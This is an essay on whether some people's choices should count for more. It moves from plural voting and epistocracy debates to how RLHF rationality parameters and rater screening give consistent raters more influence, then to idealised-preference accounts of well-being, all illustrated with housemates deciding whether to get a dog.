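Suppose Ben's votes match his interests 60 per cent of the time and Ana's match hers 90 per cent of the time. A planner who knew nothing else, and wanted to serve as many people's interests as possible, would give Ben's vote a quarter of the weight of Ana's. (The weight is 2p−1, where p is how often a person's votes match their interests, which gives 0.2 for Ben and 0.8 for Ana.) This would serve the others' interests more often and Ben's less often, without correcting any of his mistakes. If the vote were about getting a dog, lending him one for a rainy weekend would improve his judgment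 without reducing the weight of his vote.

### Choices that mix facts and values

Many decisions involve both kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether a parliament should spend more on health, which depends on what the money would achieve and on how much that matters compared with other things. The housemates can answer the two questions separately by accepting Ana's estimate of the vet's bill and then voting with it in mind.

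An election can't give extra weight to a voter's forecasts without also giving it to her values, because both go into a single mark on the ballot paper. If an economist gets three votes for being good at forecasts, she also gets three votes on whether Ben's bus route matters more than a tax cut, even though the mathematics supports extra weight only for her forecasts.

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, might reply that many value questions have right answers too. For example, it may be true that leaving a dog alone for ten hours a day is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that jury theorems can apply without realism, because a moral standard that a society has constructed for itself is enough if it exists before the vote. Some people could then have a higher p on moral questions than others.

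Even if moral experts exist, we would have to identify them before giving their values more weight. In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) notes that an exam can't just ask whether eating meat is wrong, because experts disagree. He thinks it could test how well people reason about moral problems, which he considers a reasonable sign of moral knowledge. That seems optimistic, since a clever person can argue well for a cruel policy, and one person might notice that a dog is miserable while another is still working out a theory of animal welfare.

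Good voters also need the motivation to act on their moral knowledge, and an exam can't test for that motivation because people would lie. Researchers comparing ethics professors with other professors have used outward signs of morality, such as giving to charity or phoning one's parents. Kogelmann objects that some people give to charity for the tax deduction and that some good people have no money to give.

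Moral expertise would settle fewer questions than it might seem to. If housemates are deciding whether to get a dog, and either choice is morally fine, a moral expert has no special insight into which they should choose.

### Estimating p without an answer key

People can eventually check the answers to some factual questions. After a year with a dog, the housemates could add up the vet's bills and see who was right.

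However, weights based on a short record can be badly wrong. Someone who has been right three times out of three has an estimated p of 1 and so gets infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious rule, under which a voter's weight is the share of past answers that were right, minus one half. Under this rule, the group can no longer take full advantage of one outstanding expert. They also show that when abilities are unknown, no rule is best for every possible set of abilities.

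*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem (2021)* concludes that weighting votes by competence can correct almost any incompetent electorate, even when the weights contain random errors. Errors that consistently favour one class of voters would be more worrying because they wouldn't cancel out.

In politics, we often never learn which answer was right. One alternative to scoring people on their accuracy is to have them rate one another. *Towards Group Learning (2022)* describes a model in which judges score experts and those scores determine the experts' weights. The result then also depends on the judges' own competence, so someone has to decide which judges to trust.

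Mulligan prefers a procedure called Q, which estimates competence from how people have voted in the past. A program starts by giving every voter a provisional competence p, such as 0.6. It uses these values to calculate how likely each option in each past election was to be correct, then finds the values of p that best fit those probabilities. It repeats these two steps until the values stop changing. The idea is that someone who votes alone against millions of independent voters is probably mistaken, while someone on the losing side of a near tie may well be right.

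He illustrates Q with seven simulated voters and eleven elections. Ordinary majority voting gets six right. Q produces weights that get all eleven right, without using the correct answers. It also estimates the best voter's p at 0.99, when the true value is 0.9. Instead of 2.20, that voter's weight becomes 4.60, which is more than all the other positive weights combined.

Q assumes that all the voters are trying to answer the same question, so it treats disagreement as a sign of error. If Ana and Carla agreed on every household vote and Ben always disagreed, Q would rate Ben as nearly always wrong and give him a negative weight, so his vote for a dog would count against getting one. In a national election, the same could happen to any minority whose needs differ from everyone else's, including disabled people who keep voting for services that few others use. Q therefore still depends on there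 being an independent right answer.

Q would also require officials to record how each person voted. Mulligan accepts that this would end the perfectly secret ballot, but he would keep everyone's weight secret so that nobody could boast of having more influence than a neighbour.

### Extra votes for the educated

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed unequal votes long before anyone had worked out the best weights. Under his system of plural voting, almost every adult would have at least one vote and the better educated would have two or more. People receiving poor relief would have none. Mill also held that only people not "under positive tutelage" have a claim to a voice, which would presumably exclude many people with guardians.

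Mill's main argument is that when two people disagree about business they share, one of them has to give way, and it is a greater injustice if the wiser one does. He applies this only to shared concerns. In a matter that affects just one person, that person may follow his own opinion, however much wiser the other is. So Mill would let Ben choose his own breakfast, but he could give Ana extra votes on decisions about the dog.

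Mill had two further reasons. He feared that manual labourers, who would be a majority of voters, would pass laws in the interest of their own class. He also thought that people learn what to believe from their institutions, and that they would learn from equal votes that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. He argued that being denied any vote is an insult, but that only a fool would resent someone else's opinion counting for more.

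Mill rejected wealth as a basis for extra votes, except as a stopgap. Until there was a trustworthy system of national exams, he would have awarded them by occupation, assuming that a foreman is generally more intelligent than an ordinary labourer and a banker more intelligent than a tradesman. People would have to do such a job for some time, perhaps three years, before it counted. University graduates and members of the professions would also qualify, and even the poorest person could earn the same extra votes by passing a voluntary exam.

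Miller (2015) argues in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* that Mill meant plural voting to be permanent, although many interpreters have read it as a temporary step towards equal votes. Mill's text supports Miller's reading, since Mill calls equal voting wrong in principle.

Mulligan thinks the modern theorem vindicates Mill, because a group can scale the best weights so that the least able voter has one vote and everyone else has more. But Mill insisted that the educated must never be able to outvote everyone else, and the formula has no such limit. He also required that people be able to understand why others have more votes and see that it is fair. Secret weights that a program calculated from millions of ballots would not meet that condition.

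### Brennan's argument from juries

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system in which the law gives more political power to people with more knowledge or competence. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he begins with a defendant whose jury ignored the evidence, relied on a conspiracy theory or convicted him for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that enforcing the verdict would be unjust even if it were correct. He concludes that people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions forced on them by incompetent or unreasonable decision-makers.

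Governments also make such decisions, and voters choose governments. A vote therefore gives a person a little power over everyone else, and Brennan thinks people should have to show some competence before they get it. He concedes that restricting the vote may be unjust too, because reasonable people could object to any test, but considers it less unjust than letting everyone vote. Kogelmann reports that Brennan's later work adds a jury whose members do their best but can't follow the case, which is the example most relevant to people like Ben.

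The analogy between voters and jurors is strong where voters' carelessness seriously harms others, but weaker as an argument for excluding someone from decisions about that person's own life. Jurors decide what happens to somebody else, and a person who is unfit for jury service loses no protection by being sent home. Voters are choosing their own government, so those who lose the vote must still obey it but can no longer help to remove it. Jurors also answer a question about guilt that doesn't depend on what they want, while voters are partly saying what they want.

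Brennan says people are owed competent decisions, but *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* objects that restricting the vote can't ensure them. Someone who passes an economics exam, for example, can still vote out of spite. The paper proposes instead putting the burden on political parties to offer sound choices.

### Unequal education and hidden bias

In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what ought to be done, even on moral questions, and that a well-educated population would govern itself more wisely. But he denies that this justifies giving more votes to the better-educated part of the population.

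His first reason is that educated people differ from others in more than education. If universities mostly admit rich white men, extra votes for graduates also increase the influence of any blind spots that rich white men share. This could cancel out the benefit of their education, even if they all wanted to help everyone.

A government could try to correct for this by giving extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matched the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that the sample might still contain too many racists or sexists, and nobody could reliably check. It might also have a flaw that nobody has thought of. As an example, he imagines that educated people turn out to be more sexually frustrated than others and therefore govern like puritans.

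He doesn't claim that any such bias exists. In his view, political power must be justifiable to everyone in terms that no reasonable person could reject, so a reasonable suspicion of bias is enough to block the extra votes. This argument may rule out too much, since people could suspect unknown flaws in almost any method of choosing who holds power. He admits that denying children the vote challenges his argument. His case is much stronger when there is evidence for the suspicion, as there was with the literacy tests that once kept Black Americans from voting.

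In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens restate the worry about bias as a statistical point, which doesn't depend on what reasonable people could reject. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because people at high risk are the ones who take them. Similarly, knowledge could improve everyone's judgment even if knowledgeable people aren't better judges than others.

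Suppose that learning about politics raises anyone's chance of voting correctly by 10 percentage points. Committed partisans start at 45 per cent and enjoy following politics, so they learn a lot and reach 55. Less partisan people start at 60 per cent, find politics dull and stay there. An exam on politics would then give extra votes to the partisans, who are the worse judges even though learning has helped them. The formula for the best weights uses each voter's actual chance of being right, which can't be calculated from their knowledge alone, even if knowledge raises it.

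In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed*, Brennan replies that some forms of epistocracy avoid the objection entirely, and that a concern for fair procedures doesn't lead to equal votes for all. According to Ingham and Wiens, he also argues that most people don't vote selfishly, so giving more power to advantaged groups need not harm the rest. But the partisans in the example aren't selfish. They may sincerely want what is best for the country and still read only the newspapers that agree with them.

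### Whether knowledge makes people vote better

There is plenty of evidence that voters know little. Mulligan reports that fewer than a quarter of Britons can name their Member of Parliament. Formal education is the strongest predictor of political knowledge, and the studies he cites suggest that education increases it. Educated people also tend to show less racial prejudice. But he also cites research by Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel on health-care myths as evidence that some of the most knowledgeable voters are among the least rational.

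None of this measures whether educated people vote better. To find out, researchers would have to establish which option was best in many elections and then compare how more and less educated people had voted. As Ingham and Wiens point out, defenders of epistocracy avoid judging which options were best because people reasonably disagree about that. Conscientious people also tend to get more schooling and, in some countries and periods, to be more conservative. An exam that rewarded schooling might therefore move elections to the right, and whether that improved the results would depend on whether the conservatives' views were correct.

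The evidence that education increases knowledge is much stronger than the evidence that giving educated people extra votes would improve decisions. Mulligan, who designed his system to be the most promising of its kind, says he has no idea whether it would produce better results than one person, one vote. The case for weighting people by general reasoning ability is weaker still, because a logic exam is less relevant to the questions on the ballot than an economics exam.

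Equal votes also leave room for expertise, because voters who know little about economics can still help elect someone who knows a lot about it. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy can produce rule by competent people in ways that avoid the objections about disagreement and demographic bias.

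## How preference learning gives consistent people more influence

The usual method of turning people's choices into scores gives more influence to those who choose consistently. A household AI that uses it can therefore give Ana more influence than Ben without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a country would have to pass a law to give educated people extra votes.

### The standard choice model

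Most preference learning assumes that people have a score for every option and usually pick the one with the higher score, but sometimes slip. The standard formula is:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

- P(A over B) is the chance that the person picks A when offered A and B.
- r(A) and r(B) are the person's scores for the two options. The letter r stands for "reward".
- β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person's picks follow the scores.
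- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 50 per cent, large positive numbers into nearly 100 per cent and large negative numbers into nearly 0.

Suppose A scores one point more than B. Someone with a β of 0 picks at random. Someone with a β of 0.5 picks A 62 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a β of 1 and 88 per cent for a β of 2. A bigger gap between the scores also makes picks more reliable.

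Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the common version for chatbots has no β, which is the same as giving every rater a β of 1. Several research groups instead give each rater a separate β.

The name "rationality parameter" is a little misleading, because a low β can come from tiredness, a confusing screen or real indecision between two attractive weeks, as well as from difficulty with reasoning. Ana's β might be lower than Ben's if she answered when she was tired.

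### How Ana outweighs Ben

Suppose that, unlike in the earlier examples, Ana wants a dog and Ben doesn't. A week without a dog scores 0 for both. A week with a dog scores +1 for Ana and −1 for Ben, so they care equally strongly. The only other difference between them is how consistently they choose.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the dog | +1 | −1 |
| β | 2 | 0.5 |
| How often they pick the dog | 88% | 38% |
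| Pull of one pick on a shared score of 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Information in one pick | 0.42 | 0.06 |

To fit a shared score, the program predicts each pick and then corrects the score according to how wrong the prediction was. Each pick's pull on the score is β times the error. At a score of 0, the program gives the dog a 50 per cent chance, so if Ana picks it, the error is 0.5 and the pull is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The same pick by Ben has a pull of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ana's pick has more pull because the program treats a surprising pick by a steady person as good evidence that the score is wrong, but treats one by an unsteady person as probably a slip.

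Statisticians measure how much information a pick gives about a score by averaging the square of its pull. This average, called the Fisher information, equals β²p(1−p), where p is the person's chance of picking the dog. When a choice is so close that p is about one half for both Ana and Ben, one of Ana's picks carries 16 times as much information as one of Ben's. In the choice involving the dog, Ana's picks are easier to predict than Ben's, which lowers the ratio to about 7.

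Now suppose that Ana and Ben answer the same large number of questions, and the program is given their true β values. It adjusts the shared score until their pulls cancel out, at about +0.78. At that score, it predicts that Ana will pick the dog 83 per cent of the time and Ben 60 per cent, when the real figures are 88 and 38. The prediction is off by four times as much for Ben as for Ana because the program gives errors about Ana four times the weight.

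If a developer set β to 1 for both Ana and Ben to treat them equally, the dog's score would still be about +0.53. The program would match the dog's overall share of picks, which is 63 per cent because Ana's picks nearly all favour the same option while many of Ben's cancel one another out. Averaging +1 and −1 equally would give 0, so ignoring β removes only about a third of Ana's advantage.

Giving Ana extra weight would make the result more accurate if she and Ben were estimating the same fact, as with the best weights for voters. But the dog's score for Ana is different from its score for Ben.

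### Why choices cannot separate β from the score

Ben would make the same picks whether he had a β of 1 and a score of −0.5 for the dog or a β of 5 and a score of −0.1. The formula multiplies β by the difference in scores, so we can infer only the product from his choices. Someone who dreads living with a dog but often loses track of the question therefore looks like someone who picks carefully and hardly minds. Asking Ben more questions would measure the product more precisely but wouldn't separate β from the score.

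Researchers get round this by assuming, for example, that all raters share the same scores. A program can then estimate each rater's β from how closely their picks follow those scores. Developers must also fix part of the scale in advance, for example by setting everyone's β to 1 for one type of question.

The assumption of shared scores fails for Ana and Ben because they disagree about dogs. A program that fits one score for the dog but a separate β for each person can match both people's picks perfectly with a score of +1, a β of 2 for Ana and a β of −0.5 for Ben. It then treats Ben's dislike of dogs as a defect in his judgment, much as Mulligan's procedure does with voters in a minority. A score of −1 would fit just as well, with a β of −2 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, so who looks defective depends on an assumption about whose β is positive. If the developer forbids negative values of β, the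 best fit gives Ben a β of 0, and his picks have no effect on the score.

### Choosing which raters to ask

Developers pay for each answer, so they have a reason to ask the raters whose answers will be most informative. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) propose a program that chooses both the next question and who should answer it. They list "expertise, attention, and cognitive abilities" among the reasons why raters differ. Their model gives each rater a separate β for each topic, so a lawyer may answer more consistently about law than about music.

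For each available combination of question and rater, the program calculates how much information the answer would add to what it already has. It requests the most informative answer and updates its scores before choosing again. Because the formula for this information includes β squared, the program will usually choose Ana over Ben on close calls.

Liu and colleagues prove that a less consistent rater can be more informative than a more consistent one. If one option scored four points more than another for everybody, Ana would pick it 99.97 per cent of the time, so the program would learn almost nothing from her answer. Ben would pick it 88 per cent of the time, and his answer would carry about twenty times as much information as hers, because his slips show how large the gap is. This gives a developer a reason to keep some inconsistent raters, but only when everyone shares the same scores.

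They tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, estimated β for each combination, and let the program collect 5,000 answers from raters. The resulting reward model then chose one of two to four chatbot answers to each question. Its choices had an average human score of 69.7, compared with 68.7 when the program picked questions and raters at random. With larger batches of questions, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3.

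These gains are small, and they measure how well the reward model matches the scores in the whole dataset, not whether the people the program seldom asked would have liked the result. A rater the program never asks has no influence in practice, even though nobody decided to exclude that person.

### Predicting β from personal characteristics

A developer who has few answers from a person could guess that person's β from other facts about them. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do this with 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Their formula for β uses a rater's gender, age, education, employment, marital status, religion, ethnicity, location, fluency in English and experience with chatbots. They estimate the effect of each characteristic while fitting the shared scores.

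In the results, being aged 55 to 64 adds 0.28 to a person's β compared with the baseline age group. Living in the United States adds 0.16, never having married adds 0.13, being male adds 0.05 and fluent English adds only 0.01. People who are unsure whether they have used a chatbot directly have a β that is 0.08 lower. All the effects are statistically significant. Two people who give identical answers can therefore have different amounts of influence if they differ in age or marital status.

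Liu and colleagues interpret a higher β as greater rationality or expertise, and a value of zero or below as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". But because their method assumes that everyone shares the same scores, a group whose tastes differ from most people's will get a lower β even if its members answer consistently. Older raters will look more rational if they like the sort of answer that most raters like. The method also bases a person's β on their group, so if the researchers had included disability and found a negative effect, Ben would have lost influence before answering any questions.

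### An AI judge that looks for biased choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each pick instead of for each person. An AI judge estimates the probability, D, that a pick reflects a cognitive bias (a systematic error in thinking), and then β = σ(k(θ − D)). When D equals θ, β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9.

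One example is a famous puzzle about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who makes this mistake gets a low β for that pick, while one who avoids it keeps a high β, because the judge assesses the rater's answer as well as how tricky the question is.

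This has an advantage over attaching a β to Ben himself. A mistake on one question doesn't reduce the influence of his next answer, and Ana's mistakes count against her too.

The tests used two sets of questions that other researchers had written to trigger biases, one of 205 questions and one of about 30,000. Horter and colleagues simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger set, a model trained on these picks with a fixed β gave the right answer less than 2 per cent of the time. The model trained with the adjusted β gave it 67.6 per cent of the time, up from 42.4 per cent before this training.

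The judge correctly identified the more biased of two answers 82 per cent of the time. The method worked best on the biases the judge could recognise. For the 21 types on which the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate, the adjusted model beat the fixed one by over 80 percentage points. For the four types on which its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the improvement was at most one percentage point.

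The method relied on every question in these tests having a right answer. The researchers used the right answers to choose θ and k, and corrected the judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias. No such examples exist for what Ben wants. Suppose he keeps picking weeks with a Friday film club because he has paid for a year's membership. An AI judge could call this the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on with something only because of what one has already spent on it, but Ben may also just like the club.

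Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI overrule people's stated choices risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a fair answer for puzzles about probability. But when people choose how to live, experiments showing that a bias is common can't show that it explains a particular person's choice.

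### Screening out inconsistent raters

Some developers would rather remove unreliable answers than estimate β. Ghafouri and colleagues favour discounting answers that don't reflect a real opinion. They looked for such answers in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. They compared people's scores on pairs of nearly identical items and counted a person as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, on scales that run to 100 in both datasets.

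By this standard, 36 per cent of the pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main analysis gives 20 per cent, but an appendix with many more pairs gives about 55 per cent. The problem was not limited to a few careless people, since the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on more than half of the similar pairs he or she had scored, and the typical PluriHarms rater on more than a third.

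Not every difference in scores is a mistake, though. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs from the main PRISM analysis, the chatbot's replies were not identical, and a person may have good reasons to score them differently.

A stricter check left 44 cases in which someone had given different scores to an identical reply from the same model. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, and that in another 14 the rater had formed a preference on the spot. PluriHarms compared three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and 17 per cent of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

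To see how inconsistency affects group verdicts, they used another measure. They divided the variation in all of a person's ratings on one theme, such as privacy, by the variation in random selections of that person's ratings, and counted a low ratio as consistent. They then split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, and simulated majority verdicts by groups of five.

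This analysis produced the finding that screening reverses the verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. 17 verdicts changed when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Groups of five also differ by chance, so some of these reversals may have little to do with consistency.

The steadier half also rated the requests as more harmful than the less steady half did, by 13 points on average. Dropping the less steady half would change the overall average by only about half as much, since the steadier half already contributes to it. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents the full 13-point gap as the effect of filtering.

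Even so, the gap shows that screening would make the data stricter about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters pull the results towards permissiveness, but some of these raters may be drawing finer distinctions. Someone who sees no harm in asking where a bank's chief executive went to college, but great harm in asking for a neighbour's medical records, will have a high ratio. That person may have thought harder about privacy than someone who gets a low ratio by scoring every privacy question at 90.

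The researchers also tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent. Age, education, income, politics, the importance of religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences between raters. In PluriHarms, the theme of the question accounted for more than four times as much of the variation as the person answering it. This is a reason to check particular questions and answers instead of labelling people as unreliable.

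It also casts doubt on using personal characteristics to predict β. Both studies used PRISM, yet one found clear effects of age and location and the other found hardly any effect of personal traits. This may be partly because a large sample makes even small effects statistically significant. But the studies also measured different things. The estimated β depends on how well a person agrees with the shared scores. Ghafouri and colleagues measured whether people's own ratings fit together, which can be perfectly true of a group that disagrees with everyone else.

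The published PluriHarms model didn't include any disability as a trait, so the weak effect of education doesn't show that people with cognitive disabilities would pass the screening as often as others.

### When an answer expresses no preference

There is a good case for discounting some answers. Suppose Carla doesn't care whether they get a dog, and clicks the left-hand week every time to get the questions over with. If the dog is on the left in 60 per cent of the pairs, her clicks will raise its score. Counting them doesn't advance Carla's values, and it reduces the influence of the two people who do care.

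Survey researchers have known about such answers for decades. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues people's answers were only weakly related to the ones they gave months later. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Giving consistent people more weight doesn't solve this problem, because Carla very consistently clicks on the left.

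It is hard to tell Carla's answers from Ben's. Ghafouri and colleagues propose, among other checks, repeating some questions, and they treat a person who gives the same answer only about half the time as probably having no preference. With a β of 0.5 and a score of −1, Ben would repeat his answer about the dog just 53 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for Ana. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated questions per rater, which is far too few to distinguish 53 per cent from 50. Ben could easily fail the check even though he dislikes the idea of a dog as much as Ana likes it.

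A better check is whether his answers favour one week when the AI shuffles the positions of the two weeks. Someone with no preference would pick the dog 38 or fewer times in 100 choices only about 1 per cent of the time. Carla's left-hand clicks would favour neither week, because the dog would appear on each side equally often. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks one option 75 per cent of the time may have a real but weak preference worth learning from. Ben's lean of 62 per cent is smaller, but enough answers would show that it is just as real.

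They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model. An easier step is to let people say that they have no preference. Adding a "don't know" option to surveys greatly changes the results, and Carla would probably choose it. The AI would still need to find out whether Ben chose it because he didn't care or because he hadn't understood the question.

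### Separate models, rescaling and equal votes

Much of the trouble comes from fitting one score for people who want different things. A natural remedy is to fit a separate model for each person, and the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues describes several ways to do this. In the house, the AI would give the dog a score of +2 for Ana and −0.5 for Ben. The scores would at least show that Ben doesn't want a dog, and the AI could use his model for plans that affect only him.

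But the housemates still have to decide about the dog together, and the average of +2 and −0.5 is +0.75. That is barely lower than the shared model's +0.78, because Ben's low β still makes his dislike look mild. Separate models also need more data. Even with both β values given, the AI would need about seven times as many answers from Ben to estimate his score as precisely as Ana's. Some methods ask fewer questions by using information from people with similar backgrounds, but then they partly guess what Ben wants from facts such as his age and education.

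Rescaling can remove the effect of β, because β multiplies all of a person's scores by the same amount. Suppose Ben's fitted scores run from −0.5 for the dog to +0.5 for a weekly trip to the cinema, and Ana's run from −2 for the cinema to +2 for the dog. Dividing each person's scores by their largest score, ignoring its sign, makes both ranges run from −1 to +1. The dog's average score is then 0, as it should be.

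Rescaling removes real differences in how much people care along with β. If Carla would barely notice any of the options, rescaling treats her slight preferences as if they were as strong as Ben's. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the AI adds a move to another city, which Ben would hate four times as much as living with a dog. His rescaled score for the dog shrinks from −1 to −0.25, and if Ana doesn't mind moving, the average rises to about +0.38, although nobody has changed their mind about dogs. If Ben answers more consistently on some topics than on others, dividing all his scores by the same number can't correct them all.

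A simpler remedy is to give everyone an equal vote when the AI combines their preferences. The AI uses all of each person's answers to work out whether they prefer a dog or no dog, then counts one vote per person. Ana's and Ben's votes cancel out, so Carla's vote decides. Ben's occasional slips no longer count as votes for the dog, as they would if the AI pooled everyone's picks.

However, if the AI asked Ben only once, it would record the wrong vote 38 per cent of the time. If it went by the majority of his answers, the risk would fall to 28 per cent with five questions, about 10 per cent with 25 and less than 1 per cent with 101. This is Condorcet's jury theorem applied to one person's repeated answers. The theorem assumes that errors are independent, so more questions won't help if the screen misleads Ben in the same way every time.

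Equal votes also don't reflect how strongly people feel, so Ben could be terrified of dogs and still lose to two people who mildly liked the idea. The AI could ask each of them what they would give up to get their way, such as cinema trips or part of the holiday. Someone's willingness to trade one thing for another depends on the ratio between that person's own scores, so β cancels out. But these trades don't show whether a cinema trip matters as much to Ben as to Ana. Nobody can work that out from choices alone, so the housemates have to decide how to compare their feelings.

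For a decision like this one, equal votes seem the best starting point, with room for the housemates to make an exception when someone feels very strongly. The AI can still use β to work out what each person wants and how many questions to ask, but it has no good reason to use β to decide how much each person's wishes count. A hundred questions about a dog is too many to ask anyone, so it would also help to ask Ben in a way he finds easier, which could raise his β and reduce the number of questions needed.

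## Replacing a person's present values with earlier or better-informed ones

The household AI could ask Ben a few questions about a dog, instead of a hundred, and estimate his idealised preferences. It would build a model of Ben from his past choices, improve the model's information or reasoning, and count the model's answers as his.

A person's present values can also be replaced with values they once held. If a woman with dementia falls ill, her doctors might follow instructions she wrote ten years earlier, whatever she wants now.

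### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and a friend who knew where the diamond was would hardly be helping by handing him box A.

Correcting Fred's mistake doesn't change his goal, but other corrections change what a person wants. In an example from *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a robot without feelings. If Alfred knew this, he would no longer care about it in the same way.

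Full-information accounts of well-being generalise from such cases, holding that what is good for people depends on what they would want if they were fully informed. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) explains why defenders of these accounts keep adding conditions. People may want a drug because they don't know about its long-term effects, so they need information. They also need enough intellectual capacity to understand it. Facts about a film don't tell people how watching it would affect them, so they need to have experienced the lives open to them. They must also be rational enough to form desires that fit what they have learned.

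For Ana, the extra intellectual capacity might amount to a slightly better memory. For Ben, it could mean removing his disability.

Fully informed people also need different things from ordinary people. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author note that someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but a fully informed version of that person would already know them. The philosopher Peter Railton dealt with this by treating the informed self as an adviser, so that a person's good is what the informed self would want the actual self to want. An idealised Ben might love proving theorems but still recommend that the actual Ben, who finds sums hard, get a dog.

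The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who bases a person's good on desires should correct those desires. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Likewise, if wanting something makes it good for a person, it seems that the person's actual wants should be enough.

Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that an uninformed desire is, in a sense, not for the option as it really is. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other unhappy. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't available. Information gives her an accurate picture of the real one, and her own desires then determine whether it would be good for her.

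This reply also suggests where idealisation should stop. If its purpose is to give Ben an accurate picture of life with a dog, he needs to know about wet walks and chewed shoes, but he doesn't need to become good at algebra. Sobel notes that the philosopher David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination, not knowledge of every truth.

### Whether the adviser still speaks for Ben

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that people must care what their informed selves would want. Norlin (1995), reviewing her argument, gives the example of someone who freely points out friends' faults. This person's informed self would need empathy to understand how the criticism feels to the friends. But if the actual person has no empathy, they may not care what an empathetic version of themselves would want. Ben could similarly dismiss the advice of a version of himself who plans thirty years ahead.

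Rosati also worries that an account based on people's current motives leaves out their ideals about what kind of person to be. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* replies that these ideals can be among those motives. If Ben wishes he were more patient, then what he would want if he were more patient has some authority for him. But if Ana wishes Ben were better at planning and Ben doesn't, this reply gives no authority to what he would want if he planned like her.

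It is harder to say whether an idealised version of someone with a lifelong disability would be the same person. Learning what a vet charges would not change who Ben is, but growing up without his disability would have given him a different life. At some point between these two changes, the adviser becomes someone Ben has never been, and the AI has no agreed theory of personal identity with which to locate that point.

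An informed adviser might give bad advice even if he is the same person as the one he advises. Shemmer imagines an informed self who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual counterpart. So Railton's account needs the adviser to be kind. But being kind to someone means wanting what is good for them, and the account was supposed to define what is good for a person.

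Shemmer considers a limit that avoids this circle. The adviser must be able to justify the advice to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust. Otherwise the advice is an imposition. Suppose a man's informed self has converted to a religion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The informed self may want him to convert too, but the man can reasonably refuse.

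This limit suits Ben because he doesn't have to follow the whole argument himself. If he trusts Carla, she can hear it and tell him whether it makes sense. The limit also rules out a lot. If an idealised Ben had merely acquired a taste for opera, he could give Carla no good reason to sell the actual Ben's film-club membership. Shemmer thinks even this version of Railton's account fails to match ordinary ideas about well-being, but it may still be a sensible rule for an AI acting on someone's behalf.

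### Sobel's objections and the parliament of selves

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable, partly because nobody could have all the necessary experience. To compare all the first kisses a person might have had, a fully informed adviser would have to experience each as a first kiss, which is possible only once. Rosati makes a similar point about character. A person must be sensitive to fully appreciate a life of close attention to others, but insensitive to fully appreciate a life of cheerful obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both might have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

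Sobel considers an adviser who lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and this might drive the adviser mad. People's outlooks also change over time, so someone's informed self at 30 may give different advice from their informed self at 60.

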